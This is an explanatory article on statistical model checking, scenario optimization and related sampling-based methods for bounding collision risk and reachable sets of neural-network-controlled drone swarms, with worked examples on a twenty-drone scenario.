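# Statistical and conformal guarantees on the reachable sets of neural-controlled swarms

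## What is a reachable set of a swarm, and why estimate it by sampling?

A neural-controlled swarm is a group of drones, robots or vehicles whose movements are controlled by trained neural networks. Its reachable set at a given moment is the collection of all the arrangements the group could be in at that moment, given where it may start and what may disturb it on the way. Many safety questions can be answered from this set. For example, if it contains no arrangement in which two machines touch, they cannot collide at that moment. Engineers can rarely compute the set exactly, and proving an outer limit on it takes much more computation as the networks and the swarm get larger. The common alternative is to simulate the swarm many times and attach a statistical guarantee to the results. The three main methods are statistical model checking, which counts how often simulated runs fail; scenario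 optimization, which fits the smallest set of a chosen shape around sampled states; and conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set the margin around a forecast.

### The closed loop

Each agent (one drone, robot or vehicle) repeats the same cycle many times a second. It observes its own state and some information about its neighbours, and its policy, the neural network, turns that observation into an action, such as a set of motor thrusts. All the agents then move at once, so each observes something new at the next step. Control engineers call this a closed loop, because each action affects later observations. If one drone swerves, for example, its neighbours observe the change and correct their courses, and a few steps later the first drone observes those corrections.

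Agents' observations vary a good deal between systems. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), a follower drone's input consists of seven numbers for its own velocity and orientation, seven more for each of up to six neighbours, and a 72-by-12 grid of nearby obstacles from a laser scanner. The quadrotor policy in *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) has a smaller input, consisting of the drone's own state and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours, and a 3-by-3 map of distances to obstacles. That policy was trained in a simulated room 10 m on a side, run with 32 robots in simulation, and then flown on real Crazyflie quadrotors without further training.

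An invented example will recur from here on. Twenty drones share one policy, and each observes itself and its two nearest neighbours. They fly for 30 seconds at 10 steps a second, or 300 steps in total. The drones form 190 pairs, and a pair collides if its drones are less than 0.5 m apart at any step.

### Reachable set, tube and collision set

The joint state is the list of every agent's position, velocity and other variables, written as one long vector x. With three numbers for position and three for velocity per drone, the example has a joint state of 120 numbers, and a realistic model would add orientation. Once the starting state x₀ and the disturbances d have fixed values, the loop produces exactly one flight. Write Φ(t; x₀, d) for the joint state after t steps. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*,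 define the reachable set at time t as everything that Φ can produce:

R_t = { Φ(t; x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, d ∈ D }

Here X₀ holds the allowed starting states and D the allowed disturbances. The reachable tube is the whole sequence R₀, R₁, …, R₃₀₀.

The collision set C contains every joint state in which some pair of drones is less than 0.5 m apart. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, count a system as avoiding danger when its reachable set has no point in common with the unsafe set at any step, so for the twenty drones the requirement is that R_t and C never meet for t from 0 to 300. (This leaves a hole between the steps. Two drones closing head-on at 12 m/s can be 0.6 m apart at one step and 0.6 m apart on the far side of each other at the next, and no step records the crash. A careful engineer shortens the step or widens the 0.5 m.)

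A swarm's reachable set is a set of joint states, so it shows which drone positions can occur together. Suppose drone 3 flies through a doorway at second 12 in some flights and drone 7 does so at the same second in others, but never both in the same flight. Mapping each drone's possible positions at second 12 separately gives two regions that overlap, which looks like a collision. The joint set contains no state with both drones in the doorway.

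### Proof covers every state, sampling a share of them

A sound over-approximation is a computed set with a proof that it contains every reachable state of the model. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to start with a box of possible states, compute a box that must contain every possible next state, and repeat from the new box. If none of the boxes overlaps C, then no flight of the model collides, however unlikely the gusts. But the boxes also contain states that the swarm can never reach, so an overlap with C doesn't prove that a collision is possible.

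Such proofs become harder to compute as the networks, the swarm and the flight time grow. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability "the central obstacle", and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at controllers of a few hundred neurons, because the computed sets become very loose for larger ones. In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) bounded the motion of a platoon of vehicles whose networks had two hidden layers of 15 neurons. Working on the joint state took 4 seconds for one vehicle, 75 for two, 563 for three, about an hour for four and more than eleven hours for five. Splitting the problem by vehicle cut the five-vehicle time to 21 seconds with the same bounds, but the split relies on each vehicle reacting to a fixed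 neighbour, the one in front. Drones whose nearest neighbours change in flight lack this fixed structure. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) treats a controlled flight as one network applied repeatedly, and shows that even at a width of four neurons the worst case goes from polynomial time to undecidable as the limit on the number of steps is relaxed.

Simulation requires only that someone can run the loop. One flight of the twenty drones takes 6,000 evaluations of the policy, and forty drones would take 12,000. But simulating a sample of flights cannot guarantee a result for every possible flight. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts exhaustive checking of all behaviours with statistical checking of a fraction 1−δ of them, where δ is a small failure probability that the engineer chooses.

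People disagree about whether the result counts as a formal guarantee. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) grants that industry relies on sampling because it scales, but denies that it can give formal guarantees. Lindemann and colleagues use the phrase for exactly this kind of result. The disagreement seems to be mostly about terminology, since neither side thinks that finitely many simulations cover every flight. According to Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, the real difficulty is justifying a conclusion about behaviour that is absent from the data. Statistical guarantees do this with probability. Other guarantees in their survey require a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary, or some known structure in them.

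### What is random, and what counts as one sample

A share of flights depends on how often each kind of flight occurs. The reachable set doesn't include that information, since a once-in-a-century gust counts as much as still air. To sample, the engineer therefore has to choose a probability distribution for everything that varies between flights. For the twenty drones, that means the starting positions and velocities, the gusts, the sensor noise, and any randomness in the policy, since some trained policies draw each action from a distribution.

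This sampling distribution can greatly change the share of flights that a tube misses. If the engineer draws gust speeds evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, a fifth of them exceed 8 m/s. If the draws follow weather records from a sheltered site, only one in a thousand might. The same tube could miss a large share of flights under the even draw and almost none under the weather records, even though the drones are the same. Every guarantee discussed here depends on the sampling distribution and, where the flights are simulated, on the simulator.

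A rollout is one complete run of the whole swarm, and it counts as one sample. The statistical methods require samples that are independent draws from the same distribution, or at least exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The twenty drones in a rollout are not independent, because they share the same weather and react to each other. For example, a near miss between drones 4 and 9 appears in both their records. The time steps are not independent either, because each one depends on the one before it. A thousand rollouts therefore provide 1,000 samples, even though they contain 20,000 drone trajectories and 300,000 time steps.

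### Two probabilities, ε and β

Suppose the engineer has an estimated tube R̂. Its violation probability V(R̂) is the chance that a new rollout leaves the tube at any step. Nobody knows this number, but N sampled rollouts can bound it. The usual form is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct":

Pᴺ( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β

This means that, with probability at least 1−β over the draw of the N rollouts, a new rollout leaves the tube with probability at most ε. Dietrich and colleagues, who state the guarantee for the system's state at a single moment, speak of "two layers of probability". The violation probability ε applies to future flights, while the confidence error β bounds the chance that the flights already simulated were so unrepresentative that the stated bound is false.

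A small calculation shows how ε and β differ. Suppose that 2% of all flights would leave a tube fixed in advance. The chance that 300 independent rollouts all stay inside it is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.0023. So an engineer who plans to announce "at most 2%" after 300 clean rollouts has at most a 0.23% chance of being misled by luck (β). Even when the claim is true, up to one flight in fifty may leave the tube (ε). Making β smaller does not reduce ε. Dietrich and colleagues set β to one in a billion in their experiments while allowing an error rate of 5%.

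Miscounting the samples in this example can produce a false bound. If the engineer counts the 300 rollouts as 6,000 drone flights, the calculation gives an ε of about 0.1%, twenty times smaller than before, from the same data. Suppose a gust front scatters the entire swarm in 1% of rollouts. All 300 rollouts miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When that happens, the engineer reports a bound that is too low by a factor of ten, believing that the risk of such a mistake was 0.23%.

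### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is a bound on the probability of an event, such as "a flight has a collision with probability at most 1%". It doesn't require estimating a set, only recording whether the event occurs in each rollout. The engineer learns how often the swarm fails, but not where or by how much.

A stronger result is a set that contains the next rollout with high probability. In the basic version from Lindemann and colleagues, the engineer computes one number (a score) from each past rollout and uses these scores to derive a limit that the next score stays within with probability at least 1−δ. This probability is taken over both the past samples and the new one, whereas the PAC form uses a separate probability for each. The engineer can later check the same set against a no-fly zone that nobody had thought of when the simulations ran.

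High-probability coverage does not guarantee that an estimate is geometrically close to the true reachable set, because a region can be far from the estimate and still hold very little probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) measures closeness by the Hausdorff distance, which is at most r when every point of each set lies within r of the other. Guaranteeing closeness also takes far more samples than guaranteeing coverage. The paper proves that in the worst case the number of samples must grow like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, T the length of the flight and L a limit on how fast neighbouring states drift apart. For a joint state of 120 numbers, halving r multiplies the requirement by 2¹²⁰, which is more than 10³⁶. Unless a swarm of this size has special structure to exploit, sampling can support only claims about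 probability.

### From a tube to a collision bound

A tube can still answer the collision question, by a short argument. Let the estimated tube R̂₀, …, R̂₃₀₀ have violation probability at most ε, and suppose that none of its sets meets the collision set C. Take any rollout in which two drones collide. At the step where they do, the joint state lies in C. The tube's set for that step has no point in common with C, so the rollout is outside the tube. Every colliding rollout is therefore one of the rollouts that leave the tube, and so

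P(collision) ≤ P(rollout leaves the tube) ≤ ε.

If the bound on the tube is a PAC guarantee, the conclusion holds with the same confidence 1−β. The true collision probability may be much lower than ε, because a rollout also leaves the tube when a drone drifts wide without colliding. If the tube touches C, that is not evidence that a collision occurs.

The argument requires a single ε that covers the whole flight and the whole swarm. If the engineer only has a 1% risk bound for each step, the bounds over 300 steps add up to 300%, which guarantees nothing. Getting a 1% bound for the flight this way requires about 0.003% per step. Using a separate tube for each drone causes the same problem. With a 1% risk for each drone, the chance that at least one of the twenty leaves its tube can be as high as 20%. The tubes must also stay at least 0.5 m apart at every step, which is seldom possible when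 drones fly in close formation.

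## How does statistical model checking bound the chance of failure?

Statistical model checking bounds the probability that a rollout breaks a stated requirement. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula, simulates N independent rollouts and runs a program that marks each one pass or fail. The number of failures then limits how large the true failure probability can plausibly be. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues. Researchers developed it because exhaustive checkers run out of memory on large models, while a simulation only has to store the current state.

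### From a requirement to a pass or a fail

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how events unfold over time. Its two most useful operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Write d for the distance between the closest two of the twenty drones at a given step. Then G(d ≥ 0.5) means that no pair ever collides. A stricter requirement might add a recovery rule:

G(d ≥ 0.5) ∧ G(d < 1 → F≤20 d ≥ 1)

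The second half means that whenever some pair comes within 1 m, every pair is at least 1 m apart again within 20 steps (two seconds).

A monitor is a small program that reads a rollout step by step and works out whether the formula holds. For the first half it only has to check d at each step. For the second it counts consecutive steps with d below 1 m, resets the count when d recovers, and fails the rollout if the count passes 20. The engineer has to settle one awkward case beforehand: a flight that ends at step 300 with the counter at 7 has neither recovered nor missed its deadline. (The usual reading of such formulas on finite runs counts it as a fail.)

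Software can produce the monitor from the formula. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for games in which several agents learn by trial and reward, each with its own goal. One goal in a pursuit game is that an intruder eventually gets past the guard and no collision ever happens. The monitor for this goal is an automaton with a few states that record whether the breach has occurred and whether a collision has ruled out success. Building such an automaton takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but existing tools take milliseconds for ordinary formulas.

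### From the count to a bound

With the policy and the sampling distribution fixed, each rollout is a toss of the same biased coin, which lands on "fail" with unknown probability p. Suppose k of N rollouts fail. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of ε at which seeing k or fewer fails would have probability exactly β:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β

Any larger p would make so few failures even less likely. Software can compute ε as the 1−β quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and N−k. When k is zero, the equation reduces to (1−ε)ᴺ = β, and ε is close to ln(1/β)/N, or about 3/N at 95% confidence. At that confidence, 10,000 rollouts without a collision bound the collision probability by about 0.0003. One collision among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.00047, and two to 0.00063. Since the bound shrinks only as 1/N, bounding the collision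 probability by one in a million takes about three million rollouts without a collision.

The same calculation works for any event a program can detect, including a rollout leaving the tube, provided the tube was fixed before the rollouts were drawn.

Hoeffding's inequality answers a planning question: how many rollouts will put the observed failure rate within a of the true one, whatever the true one is? The answer is

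N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2a²)

For a = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 rollouts. Halving a quadruples the number. The formula is simple because it ignores the data, so it must cover the worst case, a failure probability of one half. Budde and colleagues, who call it the Okamoto bound, consider it wasteful. The Clopper-Pearson interval also needs the most samples when half the rollouts fail, but an engineer who plans for that case needs only about 9,700 rollouts for the same accuracy. The gap is much wider for rare failures. After 10,000 rollouts without a collision, the one-sided Hoeffding bound on the collision probability is 1.2%, forty times the exact Clopper-Pearson bound.

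A third formula, found in most textbooks, is the Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed failure rate. It is unsafe here because its width is zero when the sample contains no failures, so 50 flights without a collision would imply that collisions are impossible. Budde and colleagues computed how often several intervals contain the true failure probability p at 50 samples and a nominal 90% confidence. The Wald interval contained it less than 90% of the time for many values of p, while the Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding intervals met the 90% level for every value. They also found that many existing tools either rely on approximations of this kind or use the wasteful bound.

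### Deciding during the simulation

Sometimes an operator doesn't need an estimate, only an answer to whether the collision probability is below some limit, say 1%. Younes and Simmons used a test for this purpose that the statistician Abraham Wald had devised in the 1940s. The engineer picks one value on each side of the limit, for example 0.5% and 1.5%. Between them lies an indifference region, where either answer is acceptable. After n rollouts with k collisions, the test computes how much more probable these results would be at 1.5% than at 0.5%:

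Λ = (0.015/0.005)ᵏ × (0.985/0.995)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each collision triples Λ, and each clean rollout lowers it by about 1%. With an error chance β of about 5% in each direction, sampling stops and the answer is "above" once Λ reaches (1−β)/β = 19, or "below" once it falls to 1/19. For the twenty drones, 292 clean rollouts in a row are enough for "below". Each collision adds about 109 to the number of clean rollouts needed, and three collisions in the first 37 rollouts are enough for "above".

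An answer of "below" is evidence against a failure chance of 1.5% or more, which is a weaker claim than the 1% in the question. A plan fixed in advance at 292 rollouts, with no failures, would have supported a bound of 1.0%. The bound here is weaker because the test is free to stop early or carry on.

Testing whether a probability exceeds a threshold can still take far fewer runs than estimating it. *Uppaal SMC tutorial* (David, Larsen and colleagues, 2015) describes a statistical model checker for systems with random timing. In one example, several trains share a one-track bridge. Estimating the probability that a given train reaches the bridge within 100 time units took 383 runs, while testing whether that probability exceeds 0.2 took between 49 and 67 runs in five attempts. In another example, where two rooms share a heater, a test needed 902 runs and an estimate of comparable precision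 would have needed 73,778.

### The neural network as a black box

None of these formulas depends on the size of the network, the number of drones or the length of the joint state. A policy with ten neurons and one with ten million would both need 18,445 rollouts, although each rollout would take longer to compute for the larger policy.

Deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues introduced, starts with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines what follows. The neural policy makes every choice, so only chance remains and ordinary statistical model checking applies. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) reports that Gros and colleagues tested the method on a simplified Racetrack, a benchmark in which a car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible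 without hitting a wall. They found that it could evaluate a trained driver without access to the network's weights. Later work used the results to improve policies during training and built the method into a toolbox called MoGym. The review lists the need for a formal, executable model of the task as the main restriction.

UPPAAL SMC, the tool in the train example, describes a system as interacting automata with clocks, and it can also simulate physical motion from differential equations. Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, connected it to Python, so that the automata can query a network written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, while the simulation runs. The advance is practical, since engineers can test the trained controller itself in the loop under many operating scenarios.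 (The tutorial warns that UPPAAL SMC integrates its equations with a fixed time step and that the results can depend on the step size, which no confidence level accounts for.)

Adalat and colleagues apply the same counting method to learned policies for several agents in eight small games. They drew 1,000 new rollouts for each of five training runs, which gives a Hoeffding margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. In a three-player pursuit game, one agent had to avoid collisions in at least 80% of rollouts and did so in 96.9%, exceeding the requirement by much more than the margin. In a harvesting game, another agent met its goal in 81.7% of rollouts, also against a requirement of 80%. That result is inconclusive because its interval, 77.4% to 86.0%, includes 80%. These figures are averages over the five training runs, so they do not certify any particular policy.

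### One safety score for the whole swarm

A pass/fail result doesn't show how close the drones came to a collision. *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (Margapuri, Kazanjian and Kosaraju, 2025) instead scores each rollout by the smallest safety margin of any pair of agents at any time, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A rollout fails if its score is below 0.1, so near misses also count as failures. The agents in the paper run an optimisation-based controller, but the sampling step would work with a neural one.

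The bounds apply to rollouts. Each rollout gets one score, taken from its worst pair of agents, so N rollouts give N scores and the failure probability covers the whole group. The paper's term "pairwise variance" can be confusing because the formula measures differences between rollouts, while the discussion of the results describes it as variation between agents.

The study ran two and three agents at three noise levels, with 100 groups of 50 rollouts for each setting and β = 0.1. Besides Hoeffding's bound it used an empirical Bernstein bound, which shrinks when the results vary little:

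p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ̂² ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

Here σ̂² is the sample variance. At 50 rollouts, the printed formula does not support the paper's conclusion that this bound is tighter than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound adds 0.173 to the observed failure rate. The last Bernstein term is 0.143 by itself, and a single failure among the 50 rollouts raises the total added to about 0.19. For two agents at the highest noise, where 9.1% of rollouts failed on average, the formula adds about 0.24, while the paper lists 0.157. The reported success rates also seem to come from comparing each group's failure rate with the added term alone, which doesn't check whether the bound holds.

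The Bernstein bound becomes tighter than the Hoeffding bound with more data. With three agents at the lowest noise, 6.5% of rollouts failed. At that rate, one group of 50 rollouts gives a Hoeffding bound of about 24%, whereas all 5,000 together would give 8.2% with Hoeffding and 7.5% with Bernstein. These bounds assume independent scores, but the study scales every score by the largest margin seen in any rollout, which makes the scores dependent. Choosing the scale beforehand would avoid this.

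For the twenty drones, the natural score is the smallest distance in metres over all 190 pairs and all steps. Keeping this distance for every rollout also lets the engineer use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating averages. It bounds the error of the whole estimated distribution at once and needs the same number of samples as Hoeffding's inequality. With 18,445 rollouts, the engineer can therefore estimate the probability of coming within 0.5 m, 0.7 m or any other distance, each to within 0.01, and can choose the distance after seeing the data.

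### Proving one part and testing the rest

Simulating conditions where a proof is available wastes time. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that splits a system into components and gives each a contract, which is a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. Evidence for a contract can be a proof in Lean (a language whose proofs a computer checks), a series of simulated tests with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then combines the evidence. If two contracts hold with probability at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If they cover separate conditions, the tool can weight their probabilities by how often each condition occurs.

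In the first case study, a car brakes automatically behind another car. Its radar is reliable when the car in front is wide enough, and its laser sensor is reliable in clear air. The car uses the median of the radar, laser and camera readings, so two good readings are enough. A proof covers the 35% of scenes in which both conditions hold, so the tool tests only the other 65%. After eight hours, the tool guaranteed a safe distance with probability 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system for the same time, both at 99.8% confidence.

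The second case is a single quadrotor flying along a wall in simulated wind. The proved conditions cover 53% of scenes. The guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence, so the bound on the chance of failure fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. This is consistent with the idea that, if failures are very rare, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of scenes left to test.

These gains depend on the assumptions. Vin and colleagues assume the sensor specifications and the limits on how the vehicles respond to commands, and they claim soundness only for the simulated system. Neither case involves a swarm. For the twenty drones, the engineer would need a contract about how neighbours react to each other, which is much harder to prove than one about a median filter.

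### What invalidates the count

The bounds assume that the number of rollouts does not depend on their results. Suppose the engineer wants to claim a collision probability below 0.1%, and the true value is exactly 0.1%. If the engineer fixes the number of rollouts at 2,995 and makes the claim only if none has a collision, the chance of a false claim is 5%. Now suppose the engineer instead extends the test to 4,744 rollouts after one collision and to 6,296 after a second, the totals at which a fixed plan would support the claim with that many collisions. The chance of a false claim rises to 9.4%, and with no limit on extensions it rises to 100%.

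Stopping once the interval is narrow enough causes a similar error, because its width depends on the observed failure rate. The UPPAAL SMC tutorial describes this rule, with a Clopper-Pearson interval recomputed after every run, and Budde and colleagues show that it is unsound. ScenicProver avoids the error by fixing the number of tests in advance.

An engineer who wants to look at the results early can safely use Wald's test, whose thresholds already allow for stopping at any time. If p is 0.5%, the chance that Λ ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, however long the test runs. The engineer can also divide β among the looks. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this for batches of control strategies when nobody knows how many batches there will be, by giving each batch a fixed fraction of the allowed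 error that remains. With a fraction of one half, the first look may use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 5%. For 10,000 clean rollouts at the first look, this raises the bound only from 0.0003 to 0.00037.

The policy must also be independent of the test rollouts. Suppose an engineer keeps retraining a policy and replaying the same 10,000 simulated starting positions and gusts until none produces a collision. This shows that training worked on those conditions, but the bound of 0.0003 no longer applies. To get a valid bound, the engineer must finish training and freeze the policy, then test it on newly drawn conditions. Adalat and colleagues follow this order: they choose the best learner and agent with one set of rollouts and report its success rate from another.

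Testing several policies raises the chance of error, even without retraining. If ten policies each have a true collision probability of 0.1%, and each gets its own 2,995 rollouts, the chance that at least one policy has no collisions is 40%. Dividing β by the number of policies, known as the Bonferroni correction, restores the guarantee, even when all the policies face the same conditions. With ten policies, the bound from 10,000 collision-free rollouts rises to 0.00053. The Šidák correction is slightly tighter for policies tested on separate rollouts, but D'Argenio and colleagues find the gain too small to matter. The Bonferroni correction also works for several requirements on one policy. Checking a separate goal for each of the twenty drones plus the collision rule, all to within 0.01, takes about 33,700 rollouts, compared with 18,445 for one requirement.

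This correction is valid only if the list of candidates does not depend on the details of the test results. It still holds if the engineer learns only that a policy failed and moves on to the next one on a planned list. If the engineer uses the colliding rollouts for training, the next policy depends on the test data in ways that counting attempts cannot correct for, so it must be tested on fresh rollouts.

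## How does scenario optimization fit a set to sampled states?

Scenario optimization finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains every sampled state, then bounds the probability that a new rollout falls outside it. In statistical model checking, the engineer must fix the requirement or the tube before drawing the test rollouts. Scenario optimization lets the samples determine the set, but this requires more rollouts. The number of extra rollouts depends on how many adjustable values describe the shape.

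### The scenario program

Ideally, the engineer would find the smallest set that contains a new state with probability at least 1−ε. This is intractable in general, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of the swarm's states at, say, second 12. The scenario program replaces the distribution with N sampled states x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾:

minimize Vol(θ) subject to g(x⁽ⁱ⁾, θ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

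Here θ contains the shape's d free parameters, Vol(θ) is the shape's size, and g(x, θ) ≤ 0 means that x lies inside it. The classical theory requires Vol and g to be convex in θ, which lets a standard solver find the best set overall rather than just a local optimum.

*Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak, 2020) applied this program to reachable sets, using sets of the form ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ 1, which include boxes and ellipsoids. A box in n dimensions has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, so d = 2n, and the fitted limits are the smallest and largest sampled values of each coordinate. An ellipsoid can also tilt, which raises d to n(n+1)/2 + n. Another common family is the zonotope, a shape with parallel opposite faces that the engineer builds by adding line segments in chosen directions.

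Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, state a widely used sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

If computing time limits N, the engineer can solve for ε instead, as Ghosh and Duggirala (2021) do in *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems*. The bound holds for any sampling distribution and any finite N. In *A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization*, Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek (2024) emphasise both properties for scenario theory in general.

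### Support scenarios

Most rollouts have no effect on the fitted set. The samples on its faces determine the fitted box, so deleting a rollout that touches no face leaves the box unchanged. A support scenario is a rollout whose removal would change the solution. A convex program with d free parameters has at most d support scenarios.

The number of support scenarios limits the risk that a new rollout falls outside the fitted box. Among N+1 rollouts, each is equally likely to be the new one. The new rollout falls outside the box fitted to the other N exactly when it is a support scenario of the box fitted to all N+1. At most d of the N+1 rollouts are support scenarios, so the probability that the new one falls outside, averaged over possible samples, is at most d/(N+1).

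The PAC guarantee needs somewhat more rollouts, because it also covers unlucky samples. Campi and Garatti, who developed much of the theory, proved the exact condition for convex programs in 2008:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

This is the Clopper-Pearson equation with d−1 in place of the number of failures. Fitting a box with 120 parameters therefore requires as many rollouts as testing a fixed set and seeing 119 failures.

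Devonport and Arcak's test shows how conservative the guarantee can be. They studied a leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair, a system with six state variables and a conventional controller. They used a slightly better constant, e/(e−1) ≈ 1.58 instead of 2. For ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁹, they needed 1,510 samples for an ellipsoid and 1,036 for one aligned with the coordinate axes. At each of three times, the sets contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of another 46,052 samples. Fewer than 1% therefore fell outside, compared with the 5% allowed by the guarantee.

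### Choosing what to bound

The twenty drones have 60 position coordinates. The table gives the number of rollouts for several sets at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| What the engineer fits | d | Sufficient formula | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the smallest separation, whole flight | 1 | 2,964 | 1,375 |
| One radius per drone around its planned path, whole flight | 20 | 6,764 | about 4,900 |
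| A box around all positions at one step | 120 | 26,764 | about 17,900 |
| An ellipsoid around all positions at one step | 1,890 | 380,764 | about 210,000 |
| Separate boxes at all 300 steps | 36,000 | about 7.2 million | about 3.7 million |

The boxes require many rollouts, and they are also a poor test of whether drones can collide. As in the doorway example, separate limits don't capture which positions occur together. If the drones fly 1 m apart and a shared gust can push the whole formation up to 2 m to either side, neighbouring drones' boxes overlap even if neighbours stay 1 m apart in every rollout. A tilted ellipsoid can capture this shared motion, but it needs about fourteen times as many rollouts as the box.

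The engineer records the closest approach in each of 1,375 rollouts and uses the smallest value, say 0.62 m, as the threshold. With confidence 1−10⁻⁶, at most 1% of new flights have a closer approach than that, so at most 1% contain a collision. Fitting the threshold takes no more rollouts than testing the fixed limit of 0.5 m, because with d = 1 the exact condition is the same as for a count with no failures.

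Checking whether a drone might enter a no-fly zone requires a set that shows where the drones go. The radii around the planned paths show this with only 20 parameters, but the threshold doesn't show it at all. It is therefore better to choose the safety question first and then fit the set with the fewest free parameters that can answer it.

### Discarding outliers

A single freak rollout can stretch a set a long way. The engineer may drop k rollouts and refit, provided that the final set leaves out all k of them. Dietrich and colleagues give Campi and Garatti's condition for this case:

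C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

The factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which rollouts to drop. For a single threshold it is 1, since the only sensible choice is to drop the worst values. With 2,964 rollouts, an engineer can discard the seven closest approaches and still claim a violation probability of at most 1%. For the box at one step, discarding ten rollouts makes the factor about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and raises the exact requirement from about 17,900 rollouts to 26,600.

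Discarding a rollout changes the guarantee but not the swarm's behavior. If three of the seven discarded rollouts had collisions, the new threshold might be a comfortable 0.7 m even though the swarm collided in about one flight in a thousand. The guarantee permits these collisions because it allows 1% of flights to come closer than the threshold.

### Waiting to judge

The number of parameters only limits how many support scenarios there can be, and the actual number s may be much smaller. In the wait-and-judge approach, which Campi and Garatti published in 2018, the engineer solves the program first, counts s, and then computes the bound. For a convex program, ε = 1−t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

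(β/(N+1)) · Σₘ₌ₛᴺ C(m, s) tᵐ⁻ˢ = C(N, s) tᴺ⁻ˢ

This could greatly reduce ε for the 300 boxes. A steady crosswind may push many drones to their extreme positions for seconds at a time, so one rollout can hold hundreds of faces. If only 500 of 100,000 rollouts held all 36,000 faces, ε would be about 0.64%. The engineer cannot count on this in advance, though, and ε would be far larger if each face depended on a different rollout.

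Counting the support scenarios after solving the program also makes it possible to fit nonconvex sets. *Nonconvex scenario optimization for data-driven reachability* (Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak, 2024) presents two algorithms for such sets. One adds up several bell-shaped functions and keeps the region where the sum exceeds a threshold. This region can follow a bent or divided cloud of states. For these sets, d no longer limits the number of support scenarios, so the engineer has to count them, most directly by removing each sample in turn and solving the whole program again.

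### The holdout method

A simpler alternative is to split the data. The engineer fits the set to N rollouts, freezes it, and counts how many of M fresh rollouts leave it. The Clopper-Pearson bound then gives ε for a set of any shape, fitted by any method. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compared this with wait-and-judge, using 3,000 samples in total and β = 10⁻⁹.

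On a chaotic oscillator with two state variables, wait-and-judge gave ε = 3.5% after 22 minutes. The holdout method, with half the samples for fitting and half for testing, gave 1.8% in under 15 seconds. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, wait-and-judge gave 5.1% after five and a half hours, while the holdout method gave 1.9% in less than a minute with 1,000 samples for fitting and 2,000 for testing. Very uneven splits were useless. With only ten samples for fitting, the quadrotor's set was far too small (ε = 76.5%), and with only ten for testing, ε was 87.4% even with all ten inside the set.

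The holdout method removes d from the bound, but it does not make a tube fitted to too few rollouts more accurate. By the argument about N+1 rollouts, the average violation probability equals the expected number of support scenarios divided by N+1. If thousands of different rollouts determine the faces of the 300 boxes, many new flights will leave a tube fitted to a few thousand rollouts, and the holdout test will detect this. In the 2025 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues also fitted a tube to 1,500 trajectories of a simple two-variable system. Of 1,500 fresh trajectories, 138 left the tube at some step, which gave ε = 14.4%.

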